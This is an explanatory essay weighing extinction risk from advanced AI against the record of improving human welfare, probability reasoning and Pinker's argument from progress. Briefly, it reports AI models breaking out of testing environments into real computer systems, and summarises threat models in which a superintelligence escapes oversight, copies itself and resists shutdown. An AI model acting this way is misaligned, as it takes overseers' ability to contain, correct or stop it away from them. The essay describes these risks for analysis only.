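# Extinction risk from advanced AI: what long-run trends in human welfare show, and how to weigh it against other risks

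## The question, its terms and the steps of an assessment

Extinction risk from advanced AI is the possibility that artificial intelligence causes the death of every human being. Advanced AI means a system that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work and can act on its own. The possibility seems at odds with the last two centuries, in which people have come to live longer, healthier and richer lives while most predictions of doom have failed. Yet some of the people who build AI see a substantial chance that it kills everyone. The mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) observes in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* that a 30% chance within five years is not an extreme position in some circles.

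A person can accept every statistic showing that human welfare has improved and still fear advanced AI without contradiction, because a long run of improvement can end. It is harder to work out how much, if at all, the record of improvement should reduce that fear.

### The dispute of September 2026

The question reached a mass audience on September 8, 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies. He had worked as a researcher there and at its rival OpenAI for about three years in total. Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, reported that Coxon accused the two firms of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Superintelligence is AI that far surpasses people in nearly every field, and a self-improving system helps to build its own more capable successors.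 That summer, both companies had announced that their models had broken out of testing environments and gained access to real computer systems.

According to Coxon, AI developers sincerely think their work might wipe out humanity before the decade is over. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (getting an AI to pursue the goals its makers intend), replied that Coxon was correct. He put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade and added that Anthropic did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" (Axios, *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, 2026).

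Coxon and Hubinger made different claims. Coxon described what his colleagues think could happen by about 2030, without giving a probability. Hubinger gave a probability for the period to 2036. He also called the risk from existing models "low", according to PinkNews' *More than 10% chance AI could kill all humans* (2026). He was worried about rapid advances and AI that improves itself.

Other prominent researchers backed the warning. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose work underlies modern AI, told the BBC that 10% "seems a not unreasonable estimate", according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026). Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI, saw a "meaningful risk" of losing control of AI irreversibly and very soon. However, *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a senior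 Pentagon official dismissed the warning as a "doom loop". The computer scientist Wendy Hall, who advises the UN on AI, suspected it was "PR and marketing" ahead of the companies' stock market debuts.

The marketing charge is only partly convincing. Coxon told reporters that he had left two months before his equity would have vested, which counts against a financial motive in his case but not in that of Hubinger, who stayed. The numbers were also not new. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) points out that Hinton had for years given figures of 10% to 20%, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had spoken in 2025 of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". This evidence bears on whether the researchers are sincere, but they could be sincere and still wrong.

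The size of a warning's audience is also almost worthless as evidence for or against it. Coxon's post passed 150 million views, while a similar resignation post by OpenAI's Jan Leike in 2024 drew 6.1 million. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, attributes the difference partly to timing, since the public had already turned against data centers, and partly to what the scholars Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which a claim comes to seem more plausible because people keep hearing it. Such cascades can spread true claims as easily as false ones.

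The argument continued through the autumn, notably in an exchange between the psychologist Steven Pinker (*An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, 2026) and the blogger Scott Alexander (*An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, 2026).

### Where the comparison with other risks came from

By then, people had been publicly comparing AI with other dangers for three years. On May 30, 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement. Its signatories called for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority, alongside other "societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among them Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, then the two most cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. No leader from Meta had signed. Popular Science's *Big Tech's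 latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same* reported more than 350 signatories, along with critics' complaint that AI was already doing harm through exploited labor, stolen data and heavy use of resources.

The sentence expresses a view about priorities, without giving a probability or ranking the risks. The headline of the press release made a stronger claim, putting the risk "on Scale with Nuclear War". The signatories named the worst possible outcome for AI, extinction, but for pandemics and nuclear war they named the events themselves. Every pandemic so far has left survivors, as did the two atomic bombings of 1945. Anyone comparing the three risks has to decide whether to compare the chance that each kills everyone or the number of deaths to expect from each, and the order may depend on that choice.

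### Three outcomes that share the word "doom"

Three terms keep these outcomes apart:

- Extinction is the death of every human being.
- An existential catastrophe is extinction, or a permanent loss of most of what humanity could become. Lasting disempowerment would qualify: people survive but never again control their own future.
- A global catastrophe kills a large share of humanity but leaves survivors.

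The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *existential risks*, drew a similar line between "endurable" harms, from which the victims can recover, and "terminal" ones, which annihilate them or cripple them permanently. Extinction is a catastrophe, in the sense that matters to decisions, only if it comes early. Hilary Greaves notes in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that humanity will die out eventually, at the latest in the heat death of the universe, and that an end as late as physics allows would not be a catastrophe in that sense. This distinction doesn't affect estimates for the next ten or hundred years, since any extinction in that time would be early.

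An invented example shows how much the choice of outcome matters. A forecaster believes there is a 5% chance that AI will lead to an event this century that kills a large share of humanity, and a 2% chance that such an event, if it happened, would leave nobody alive. The forecaster also sees a separate 3% chance that AI will permanently take control this century without mass killing. The example assumes that the survivors of any mass killing would recover.

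| Question put to the forecaster | Answer | How it follows |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI cause extinction? | 0.1% | 5% × 1/50 |
| Will AI cause an existential catastrophe? | 3.1% | 0.1% + 3% |
| Will AI cause a global catastrophe? | 4.9% | 5% × 49/50 |
| Will AI cause any of these? | 8% | 5% + 3% |

The lowest and highest answers differ by a factor of eighty, and the forecaster has not changed a single belief.

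Real estimates have this problem. Researchers often quote their p(doom), short for the probability of doom, but some of them mean literal extinction while others include the collapse of civilization or the loss of human control over society (Scribner 2026, *Here's how AI could kill us all*). Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher who supported Coxon, wrote of "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)", which led Sebastian Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, to ask what outcomes could be similarly bad. Christiano warned that "most people could die", which falls short of extinction. The abbreviation "x-risk" usually stands for existential risk, but Gowers uses it only for extinction by AI.

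Hinton's estimates, for example, have been reported as probabilities of different outcomes. Axios gives his 10% to 20% as the chance that AI causes human extinction, while Lichtenberg gives the same range as the odds of an AI-driven "catastrophe". *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) quotes Hinton as giving a 10% chance that AI wipes out humanity within 20 years, and as saying in April 2024 that the "existential threat" was more than 50%. Hinton may have changed his mind between the two remarks, but part of the gap could be because they describe different outcomes.

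### What kind of number 10% is

Gowers wants a number for the probability of extinction because even a small reduction in it would save many lives on average. More than eight billion people are alive, so lowering the probability by a tenth of a percentage point saves an average of over eight million lives. This calculation needs a probability, but the word "probability" has two meanings, and only one of them can be used here.

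A frequency comes from counting cases, as when an insurer follows a million drivers for a year and records what share of them crash. A credence is a person's degree of belief, stated as a number. Nobody has a set of comparable cases in which to count how often AI causes extinction, so Hubinger's 10% can only be a credence, and he presented it as one ("I personally think"). Bostrom likewise treated the probability of an existential risk as a "best current subjective estimate". He added that betting odds, a common way of measuring such estimates, fail in this case because only a fool would bet on human extinction, since the winner could never collect. Critics such as Jake Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, object that such figures are guesses that the public mistakes for expert findings.

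A credence still has to obey the rules of probability. Since extinction is one form of existential catastrophe, nobody can consistently give extinction the higher probability. Risks over different periods can be compared by converting them to a hazard rate, the chance that an event happens in a given year if it has not happened before. If that rate, h, stays constant, the chance of getting through n years is (1 − h)ⁿ. A 10% risk over ten years then means (1 − h)¹⁰ = 0.9, so h is about 1.05% a year. Hinton's 10% over 20 years works out at about 0.53% a year, roughly half as much. The constant rate is a simplification. Hubinger thinks the risk is low now and will rise as AI improves itself, so by his account most of the danger would fall late in the decade.

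People form credences by taking an outside view, which starts from the record of similar cases, or an inside view, which starts from how the case at hand works. Someone planning a new kitchen takes the outside view by asking how long other people's kitchens took, and the inside view by adding up the days needed for plumbing, wiring and tiles. The past cases that the planner accepts as comparable are the reference class, and the base rate is how often an event occurred among them. If seven of ten comparable kitchens ran late, the base rate for running late is 70%. There are plenty of past kitchen projects to use, and little disagreement about which ones are comparable.

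Most of the argument about extinction risk from AI is over which reference class to use. No past technology has killed everyone, so a person who classes AI as a technology will start from a very low estimate. Hinton instead compares AI to a species more intelligent than humans. Benthall reports that Hinton told the BBC that anyone who wants to know what life is like for a species that is not the most intelligent one around should "go ask a chicken". Neither choice is obviously unreasonable, but Hinton's suggests a much higher risk.

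### How AI is supposed to be able to kill everyone

The inside view requires a causal story, usually one of loss of control or misuse. Bensinger and colleagues, who write for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned of extinction, argue for loss of control in four steps: AI progress will not stop at the human level, systems beyond that level will very likely pursue goals, those goals will very likely be the wrong ones, and a superintelligence with the wrong goals would be lethal. As Scribner summarizes the fear, such a system might escape oversight, copy itself and resist attempts to shut it down. In cases of misuse, people intend the harm and AI helps them cause it, for example by making a biological weapon easier to design. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) sorts the possibilities by who,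 if anyone, intends to kill: states, institutions, individuals, the AI itself, or nobody. In its scenario without intent, machines come to dominate the economy, solar panels replace farmland because they are more profitable, and most people starve. The paper covers the killing of "all or almost all" humans, a slightly looser threshold than extinction.

Critics dispute different parts of these stories. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, says he has never seen a sophisticated explanation of how a superintelligence that wanted humanity dead would kill every last person. His objection counts somewhat against claims of extinction, but much less against claims of a global catastrophe. The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, doubts that agents built on language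 models can become superintelligent on their own. He sees the present danger in one narrow type of agent, which has hacking tools and few safety checks and runs for long periods without supervision. Benthall remarks that people in the misuse stories are killed by a virus or a nuclear weapon, so experts on viruses and nuclear weapons should have a large say in judging how likely the stories are.

### The steps of an assessment

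Since neither view settles the matter alone, it makes sense to start with the outside view, because that is where the data are, and to turn to the inside view once the limits of the data are clear. Comparing AI with other risks requires an estimate of the risk from AI, so the comparison comes after both. The steps are listed below in order, each with a question to answer.

1. Read the record of mortality and welfare. What has improved over two centuries, by how much, and what kinds of danger would never appear in such figures?
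2. Test the argument from progress. Does past improvement give any reason to think that a new technology will not kill everyone?
3. Turn the record of survival into a probability. Given how long humanity has lasted, how high could the yearly chance of extinction be?
4. Allow for catastrophes larger than any in the record. How much should the estimate rise because the worst event so far may not be the worst possible?
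5. Choose what to compare advanced AI with. Which reference classes are defensible, and how far apart are the base rates they yield?
6. Build an estimate from causes. What would have to happen for AI to kill everyone, and how likely is each event if the ones before it have occurred?
7. Use the numbers of experts and forecasters. How much should their credences count when they disagree so widely?
8. Put AI on one scale with nuclear war, pandemics and natural hazards. Which risk is largest once the outcome and the period are the same for all of them?
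9. Weigh the risk against the expected benefits of AI and against other uses of money. What is a given reduction in the risk worth?
10. Draw the conclusions. Which of them hold under any reasonable choice at the earlier steps, and which depend on a single choice that a sensible person could reject?

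## Reading the record of mortality and welfare

People who argue from progress rely mostly on five statistics: child mortality, life expectancy at birth, extreme poverty, and death rates from famine and from natural disasters. The child mortality values for 1800 and 1950 in the table below come from *Child and infant mortality* (Roser, Ritchie and Dadonaite, 2013). For 2024, *Levels & Trends in Child Mortality* (Sharrow, Hug and colleagues, 2026) gives the latest estimate from the UN group that tracks child deaths. Scoop's *UN Projects World Population To Peak Within This Century* reports the UN's latest life expectancy figure. The disaster rates come from Pinker's *Enlightenment Now* (2018), which the blog Strata of the World summarizes in a review.

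| Series | Early value | Later value | Latest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newborns who die before age five | 43% (1800) | 22.5% (1950) | 3.7% (2024) |
| Life expectancy at birth | about 29 years (1800) | about 46 years (1950) | 73.3 years (2024) |
| People in extreme poverty | about 75% (1820) | over 40% (1990) | about 10% (2025) |
| Famine deaths per 100,000 people a year | roughly 40 (1870–1980) | – | 1 or 2 (1980 to the mid-2010s) |
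| Natural disaster deaths per 100,000 people a year | about 8 (1950s) | – | about 1 (2010s) |

The figures in the lower rows are much less reliable than those in the upper rows. The World Bank's poverty estimates rest on household surveys that go back only to about 1981. The figure for 1820 uses a different definition of poverty. It is the economic historian Michail Moatsos's estimate of how many people could not afford minimal food, heating and shelter. The Bank also changes its poverty line. In June 2025 it raised the line from $2.15 to $3 a day, adjusted for local prices, and its count of extremely poor people in 2022 rose by about 125 million, though nobody had become poorer.

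The famine rates are even rougher. Alex de Waal, who studies famine, counted close to a million deaths a year in great famines between 1870 and 1980, and less than a tenth as many in the following decades. Dividing by the population of each period gives the rates in the table.

A single event accounts for most of the starting value in the disaster row. Pinker's figures come from EM-DAT, an international disaster database, which lists a flood in China in 1959 with two million deaths. Averaged over the decade, when the world had about 2.8 billion people, those deaths make up roughly 7 of the 8 annual deaths per 100,000. China was also suffering a famine in 1959, so some of the same deaths may be counted in both the disaster and famine rows.

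### When the improvement began

For most of history, about half of all children died before growing up. Max Roser's *Mortality in the past* (Our World in Data, 2019) collects estimates from ancient Rome, medieval Japan, imperial China, the Americas before Columbus and many other places, and they differ little. Roser finds no sign that any society made large and lasting progress against child mortality before the modern era.

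Charts of this history usually turn upward at about 1800, which is a fair date for a few countries in northwestern Europe but too early for the world as a whole. Global life expectancy rose by only about three years during the nineteenth century and has risen by about forty since. Child mortality took 150 years to halve, from 43% in 1800 to 22.5% in 1950, and then fell by five-sixths in the next 74 years. It fell fastest between 2000 and 2015, by 3.9% a year according to Sharrow and colleagues.

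These figures also cover different ages, so the apparent improvement between them may never have happened. Roser's "half" is the share of children who died before about 15, because archaeologists can tell a child's skeleton from an adult's but often cannot determine the exact age. The 43% for 1800 is the share who died before five.

### How researchers reconstruct deaths before 1800

Sweden founded the first national statistical office in 1749, and its records show that between 1750 and 1780, 40% of children died before age 15. For almost everywhere else, researchers have to use parish registers, skeletons and studies of living hunter-gatherers. The priests who kept parish registers often left out babies who died soon after birth. Skeletons also tend to undercount infants, because small bones decay faster and parents rarely gave infants elaborate burials. Present-day hunter-gatherers often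 live on marginal land and trade with their neighbors, so their death rates may differ from those of prehistory.

The first two weaknesses make the rate look lower than it was. Anthony Volk and Jeremy Atkinson, who collected most of the studies that Roser uses, call the historical figures conservative for this reason. They tried to limit the hunter-gatherer problem by including only groups with little access to modern food, medicine or sanitation. In those groups, an average of 48.8% of children died before puberty, almost the same as in the historical societies. At Indian Knoll, a site in Kentucky from about 2500 BCE and the only prehistoric case in the sample, the figure was 56%.

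Population growth provides a separate check that doesn't depend on skeletons. Between 10,000 BCE and 1700, the world's population grew by about 0.04% a year, or around 1% per generation. Couples must therefore have had, on average, barely more than two children who became parents themselves. But women gave birth far more often than that. In one Bavarian village in the eighteenth century, married women had 5.6 children on average, of whom 2.8 died before 15. With so many births and so little growth, a large share of people must have died before they could become parents. However, this argument applies only to the long-run average. Populations could have grown for centuries and then fallen because of plague or famine, and the scattered burial sites would not reveal those swings either.

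Global estimates for the nineteenth century combine records with a good deal of inference. Our World in Data's *Child mortality rate* (2026) joins the UN group's estimates, which begin in 1932 for some countries, to an older series from Gapminder, a Swedish foundation, which goes back to 1800. Many early records give only infant mortality (deaths in the first year of life). Our World in Data (2025) explains that Gapminder's compiler used regression to estimate deaths before age five from these records. He worked out how the two rates are related in places where both are known, then applied that relationship to places where only infant mortality is known. These estimates are off if toddlers in 1800 faced different dangers from toddlers in the places he used.

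The main finding holds despite these doubts. Even if the true figure for 1800 was 33%, ten points below the estimate, child mortality has fallen by almost nine-tenths. The doubts matter more for finer claims, such as whether child mortality was already lower in 1800 than in 1700.

Recent figures have gaps too, and the gaps are largest where child death rates are highest. According to UNICEF's *Key facts and findings* (2026), the twenty countries with the highest death rates had 44% of the world's under-five deaths in 2024 but supplied only 11% of the data points since 1990. Revisions to the data can also be mistaken for real changes. *2024 Under 5 Child Mortality* notes that one release added 209,000 deaths to the previous estimate even though mortality had fallen, largely because the UN had raised its estimate of Africa's population.

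### What life expectancy at birth measures

Life expectancy at birth is the average age at death of an imaginary group of newborns who face, at every age, the death rates of a single year. It is easy to misread as the age at which a typical adult dies. An invented population of 100 newborns shows the difference. Suppose that 40 of them die at age two and the other 60 live to 60:

(40 × 2 + 60 × 60) ÷ 100 = 36.8 years

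Nobody in this population dies at anything near 37. Now suppose that better hygiene and vaccines cut the early deaths from 40 to 4, while adults still die at 60:

(4 × 2 + 96 × 60) ÷ 100 = 57.7 years

Life expectancy has risen by 21 years, although adults live no longer than before. If medicine then lets adults reach 75, life expectancy rises to 72.1. In this order, falling child deaths account for 59% of the total increase. If the adults' gain comes first, the share is 74%, because saving a child adds more years when adults live longer. There is no single correct split, but falling child deaths account for more than half of the increase in either order.

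The example resembles the real history. At an Iron Age site on Mallorca where about half the children died, archaeologists estimated a life expectancy of 23, which is compatible with many people reaching their fifties. Pinker's data show that people of every age, adults included, can now expect to live more years than their ancestors could at the same age.

Period life expectancy applies one year's death rates to a whole lifetime, so it falls sharply in a year with unusually many deaths. For a baby born during a pandemic, it is calculated as if the pandemic's death rates would last for the baby's whole life.

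### Three great setbacks

Historians estimate that the influenza of 1918, the worst pandemic of the last hundred years or so, killed between 17 million and 100 million people, or roughly 1% to 5% of everyone alive. Much of the uncertainty comes from countries such as India and China, where records were poor. Life expectancy in the United States fell by almost 12 years in 1918 and recovered the next year.

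China's famine of 1959–61 killed tens of millions of people, with 30 million a common estimate. The government caused it by forcing peasants into communes, taking grain on the basis of inflated harvest reports and continuing to export food. One government's policies thus produced a visible dip in global life expectancy during a period of otherwise rapid progress, although a chart of ten-year averages hides much of it.

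Covid-19 mainly killed older people. The United Nations (2025) reported that global life expectancy rose by five years between 2000 and 2019 and then fell by almost two. By 2023 it had recovered to 76.3 years for women and 71.5 for men, according to the Global Burden of Disease study, a large international project that makes its own estimates (Daily Sabah's *Global life expectancy returns to pre-Covid levels, new research shows*). Child deaths did not rise during the pandemic, but the yearly drop shrank from 175,000 in 2019 to 7,000 in 2021, before growing to 237,000 in 2022.

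The long-run trend resumed after all three events, but famine still occurs. The UN-backed system that classifies hunger crises confirmed famine in parts of Sudan in 2024 and in Gaza in 2025.

### Child deaths after the cuts in health aid

The decline in child mortality was slowing well before governments cut aid. Between 2015 and 2024 the under-five death rate fell by 1.5% a year, less than half the earlier pace. The uncertainty range is 0.8% to 1.9%, so the decline slowed even at the favorable end. About 4.9 million children under five died in 2024, compared with 13 million in 1990.

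Health aid then fell by 26.9% in 2025, as the United States and other donors sharply reduced their spending. The UN group's estimates stop at 2024, and all published estimates of the effect on global child deaths come from models. In December 2025 the Gates Foundation (2025) released a projection by the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation that under-five deaths would rise from 4.6 million in 2024 to 4.8 million in 2025, the first increase this century. The institute's figure for 2024 is lower than the UN group's 4.9 million, so comparing the UN figure for 2024 with the institute's figure for 2025 would make the projected rise look like a fall.

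By October 2026 the outlook had changed slightly. The latest projections, which allow for the cuts, show the decline in child mortality "barely continuing" (Parrou and Kraus, 2026, *Child mortality fell to a record low. Then progress stalled*).

Estimates of the wider toll vary greatly. Kenny and Sandefur (2025), in *Update on Lives Lost from USAID Cuts*, calculated that the fall in American aid spending may have caused between 500,000 and 1,000,000 deaths. *Impact of two decades of humanitarian and development assistance* (2026) projects 9.4 million additional deaths by 2030 if funding keeps declining as it has, and 22.6 million, including 5.4 million children under five, if the cuts are severe. Sharrow and colleagues expect 27.3 million under-five deaths between 2025 and 2030 if earlier trends continue, so severe cuts would increase deaths in that age group by about a fifth.

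Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, and Elon Musk, who led the effort to close the US aid agency, have said that no deaths are linked to the aid cuts. *Trump's team says 'no children' died from USAID cuts* (Daniel, Augustine and colleagues, 2026) describes the deaths of three children, including a ten-year-old Nigerian boy who had an asthma attack. Their parents think the loss of aid-funded services contributed. These cases are good evidence against a claim of zero, but they can't show whether the total is in the thousands or the millions. The Center for Global Development's *We Don’t Know the Impact of Humanitarian Aid Cuts* (2026) attributes this uncertainty to a lack of representative data from places in crisis. The cuts have made this shortage worse by weakening the systems that collect such data, including the famine early warning network, as the same think tank's *Congress: Please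 Help Restore Lifesaving Data Systems* points out.

The long decline in deaths appears to have slowed greatly and may have reversed in 2025. A rise of 200,000 deaths, or about 4%, would be terrible but small compared with the fall of eight million in annual deaths since 1990.

### What the series leave out

A global average can improve while some places stay far behind. A boy born in Chad is 39 times as likely to die before five as a boy born in Norway, according to Parrou and Kraus, and his chances of surviving to that age are roughly those of a Norwegian child a little over a century ago. Death rates can also fall while the number of deaths rises. In sub-Saharan Africa, the share of babies who die in their first 28 days dropped from 4.5% in 1990 to 2.7% in 2024, but the number of these deaths rose from 998,000 to 1,084,000 because many more babies were born. Still, the gap can close quickly.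 Rwanda has cut its under-five death rate by 80% since 2000.

None of the five series covers animals. People now slaughter more than 80 billion land animals for food each year, many times the number in 1950, and most of them live on factory farms. The United Nations' *With fewer than five years to 2030, a decisive final push* (2026) says that extinction risk is getting worse across all the groups of species it tracks. Whether the world has become better overall depends on how much these losses count, which mortality data cannot settle. The same report describes violent conflict at its highest level in decades, but these series reflect conflict only through the people it kills.

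The mortality record also leaves out disasters that nearly happened. On September 26, 1983, a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. The mortality figures for 1983 would be the same if the alarm had never sounded.

All five series measure deaths and poverty that occurred, not the chance of outcomes that did not occur. Suppose that every year since 1950 had carried a 0.1% chance of an event that killed everyone. The probability of reaching 2024 would have been 0.999⁷⁴, or about 93%, and every number in the table could still be what it is today. By Gowers's arithmetic, a risk of that size amounts to an average of over eight million deaths a year, more than the number of children under five who died in 2024. The statistics would include no deaths from this risk until the event happened.

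## Testing the argument from progress

People who argue from progress usually cite the figures on deaths and poverty, then add that life improved because people became good at solving problems and that AI will be one more problem to solve. Steven Pinker has argued this at the greatest length, first in the chapter on existential threats in *Enlightenment Now* and in a 2018 newspaper essay adapted from the book. *Pinker and Tupy tout worldwide progress, espouse an objective morality* (2026) describes how he restated the record of progress in early 2026 with Marian Tupy of the Cato Institute. That autumn he defended his view of AI against Scott Alexander.

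### Pinker's five premises

Pinker's writings from 2018 to 2026 contain five premises:

1. Life has improved because people identify problems and solve them.
2. Engineers test technologies and make them safer as they develop them.
3. Predictions of doom have a poor record.
4. Alarm does harm, even when the people raising it mean well.
5. Intelligence is the ability to solve particular problems. It does not bring a wish to dominate, and it cannot grow into unlimited power.

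In the 2018 essay, Pinker concludes that extinction by AI resembles the Y2K bug, a software fault that many people expected to cause chaos on January 1, 2000.

The claims about solved problems, safer technologies and failed predictions rest on history and would apply to any new invention. The claim about intelligence is about AI itself, and its strength doesn't depend on whether human welfare has risen or fallen over the past two centuries. The claim about alarm concerns how people should talk about a risk, which doesn't affect how large the risk is. Pinker accepts this when he writes that people's emotions "are irrelevant if the risks are real".

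### Solved problems and new dangers

Pinker does not think progress is automatic. He wrote in Quillette's *Enlightenment Wars* in 2019 that progress comes from solving problems, that solutions create new problems, and that the record "certainly does not mean that we should stop worrying". He claims that problem-solving works, even on a global scale. His examples include the end of nuclear tests in the atmosphere, the repair of the ozone layer and an 85% cut in nuclear arsenals.

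These are good examples of countries acting together against a shared danger, but weaker evidence that such dangers go away, since an 85% cut in nuclear warheads still leaves more than 10,000.

Pinker also argues that technology has made this era uniquely safe, because people can now track asteroids and might one day cool a supervolcano before it erupts. Such technology does reduce the risk of extinction, but only very slightly, because the natural risk is already low. By Pinker's own figure, a typical mammal species lasts around a million years, which suggests a natural extinction risk of roughly one in a million a year. If technology removed all of that risk but created a new risk of one in 100,000 a year, humanity would be ten times as likely to die out each year as before.

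The general objection, published in the magazine *Palladium*, is that actual outcomes have improved while the range of possible outcomes has become worse. Imagine a town of 10,000 people where floods drown ten people every year. The town builds a dam that stops the floods but has a 0.5% chance each year of bursting and killing everyone. Expected deaths have risen from 10 a year to 50 (0.5% of 10,000). Yet there is a 78% chance (0.995⁵⁰) that the dam will hold for 50 years, in which case the town will record no drownings during that time.

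Émile P. Torres, a philosopher who studies human extinction, takes a similar view in *A Detailed Critique of One Section of Steven Pinker’s Chapter “Existential Threats”*, written under the name Phil Torres. Torres accepts much of the good news about health and wealth but points out that technologies with both peaceful and destructive uses are becoming more powerful and easier to obtain.

Pinker answers this in his essay by calling it a misconception that ours is the first civilization able to destroy itself. He argues that most past civilizations were destroyed, and that better farming, medicine or weapons could have saved them. He is right that ignorance has killed a great many people. However, when a past civilization fell, people elsewhere carried on, which could not happen after a disaster that killed everyone.

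The *Palladium* argument is also limited, because it shows that death rates can fall while danger rises, but not that this is happening with AI. Each technology needs to be examined separately, since nuclear weapons clearly widened the range of possible outcomes, while the smallpox vaccine narrowed it.

### Ehrlich's famines and Simon's bet

In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the biologist Paul Ehrlich made the most famous failed prediction of doom. He wrote that humanity had lost the battle to feed itself and that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s, whatever anyone did. Famines in that decade killed a few million people. Farmers were already planting new high-yield wheat, and India's wheat harvest grew from about 12 million tonnes in 1965 to 20 million in 1970. Couples were also starting to have fewer children, and according to Pinker, population growth had peaked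 in 1962.

In 1980 the economist Julian Simon challenged Ehrlich to bet on whether raw materials would become scarcer. Ehrlich and two colleagues picked five metals (copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten) and bought $200 worth of each on paper. Simon would pay the difference if the bundle cost more than $1,000 in 1990, adjusted for inflation, and Ehrlich would pay if it cost less. The world's population grew by more than 800 million over the decade, but the price of the bundle fell to about $424, and Ehrlich mailed Simon a check for $576.07.

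Pinker explains such results much as Simon did. When a resource becomes scarce, its price rises, so people use less of it, mine deposits that were not worth mining before, or find a substitute. Ehrlich had calculated what would happen if people kept behaving as they had, but people changed their behavior.

Simon was also lucky, because Ehrlich would have won the same bet in most other ten-year periods since 1900, as the economists Katherine Kiel, Victor Matheson and Kevin Golembiewski later calculated. The bet is therefore weak evidence about metal prices. The famine forecast failed much more clearly, because it was dozens of times too high.

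Ehrlich's mistake is a good reason to distrust any forecast of disaster that assumes nobody will react. But people reacted to food shortages because they could see them coming, in rising prices and poor harvests, and because a bad year left nearly everyone alive to do better the next. Even Norman Borlaug, who bred the new wheat, took the worry about food seriously. In his 1970 Nobel lecture, he called the larger harvests a temporary success that gave humanity breathing space.

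### How a prediction gets onto the list

Pinker's list of failed prophets is long partly because it includes the Hebrew prophets, the Book of Revelation, televangelists, men with sandwich boards and more than 250 Hollywood films. Torres objects that religious prophecies and scientific warnings rest on completely different grounds, even if both call for caution. Hardly any of the older prophecies were about extinction, either. In *Every Day Feels Like a Funeral*, Torres (2026) writes that for nearly all of Western history virtually everyone thought humanity was indestructible. Ehrlich's forecast wasn't of extinction either, since most people would have survived. The list of failed predictions of human extinction is therefore much shorter.

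Such lists tend to leave out warnings that came true, because people remember those as part of the disaster, and this makes predictions look less reliable than they are. In a 2015 talk, for example, Bill Gates warned that if anything killed more than ten million people in the coming decades, it would most likely be an infectious virus rather than a war. The World Health Organization later estimated that Covid-19 caused about 15 million deaths in its first two years.

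A third group of warnings may have proved false because people acted on them. Y2K is Pinker's main example of a false alarm. Programmers had stored years as two digits, and experts feared that computers would confuse 2000 with 1900 and that planes, power plants and banks would stop working. The world spent around $100 billion on repairs, and almost nothing went wrong. Pinker rejects the programmers' claim to credit, pointing out that many countries and small businesses did nothing to prepare and had no trouble either.

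Torres replies that Pinker's own source, a short *New York Times* article with a video, is more balanced than he is. It calls much of the fear overblown but some of the concerns legitimate, and it credits the Y2K work with helping financial markets reopen quickly after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Pinker's argument is stronger, because the right way to test whether preparation mattered is to compare with places that did not prepare. The test is still imperfect, since a small business that did nothing may have been running software that its supplier had already fixed.

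The ozone layer is a clearer case on the other side. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that gases used in spray cans and refrigerators would destroy it, and in 1987 governments agreed to phase the gases out. Pinker counts this as a solved problem, but the warning prompted the solution, so the case supports his first premise and weakens his fourth.

Many modern warnings are also probabilities, which a year without a catastrophe cannot refute. Pinker (2026) reports in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* that Alexander has put the chance of extinction by AI at between one in five and one in three. Alexander also co-wrote "AI 2027", a scenario from April 2025 in which AI kills everyone in mid-2030. Its authors then thought 2027 the most likely year, though their median estimates were later. If 2027 passes without a catastrophe, the scenario may well be listed as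 a failed prophecy. Yet someone who gives extinction a one-in-three chance thinks humanity will probably survive.

Suppose ten people warn of ten unrelated disasters, each gives a probability of 10%, and all ten are right about the odds. There is a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) that none of the disasters happens. If none does, an observer who remembers the warnings but not the probabilities will think all ten people were wrong.

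A poor record makes the next warning less informative, but it doesn't make the danger less likely than it seemed before the warning. Suppose someone puts the chance of a disaster at 1% and then hears an expert warn of it. If experts warn in 90% of the cases where the danger is real and 30% of the cases where it is not, the warning should raise the estimate to about 2.9%. If experts warn equally often in both kinds of case, the warning gives no information, and the estimate stays at 1% rather than dropping to zero. This supports the remark in *Why Can't Steven Pinker and AI Safety Altruists Get Along?* (2018) that past mistakes are no reason to "write off all such worries".

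Finally, a correct prediction of extinction could never appear on the list, because nobody would be left to record it, so the number of such predictions will be zero however large the danger is. Torres mentions this as one of several biases that Pinker leaves out. Pinker discusses only biases that make people overestimate danger, such as the tendency to judge an event likely because it is easy to imagine. It would be fairer to judge forecasters only on predictions of disasters that would have left survivors. Ehrlich still does badly on that test, but the people who warned of a pandemic do well.

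### The costs of alarm

Pinker's best evidence that alarm does harm comes from war. American fears of a nonexistent "missile gap" with the Soviet Union set off the nuclear arms race of the 1960s, and fear of Iraqi nuclear weapons helped justify the invasion of 2003. Governments could make a similar mistake with AI, for example by rushing to build a dangerous system because they wrongly believe a rival is about to do so.

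Pinker also argues that people can worry about only so much, and that exotic dangers distract them from climate change and nuclear war. The blog post on Pinker and AI safety altruists objects that this argument assumes its conclusion, since whether AI deserves the attention depends on how serious the risk is.

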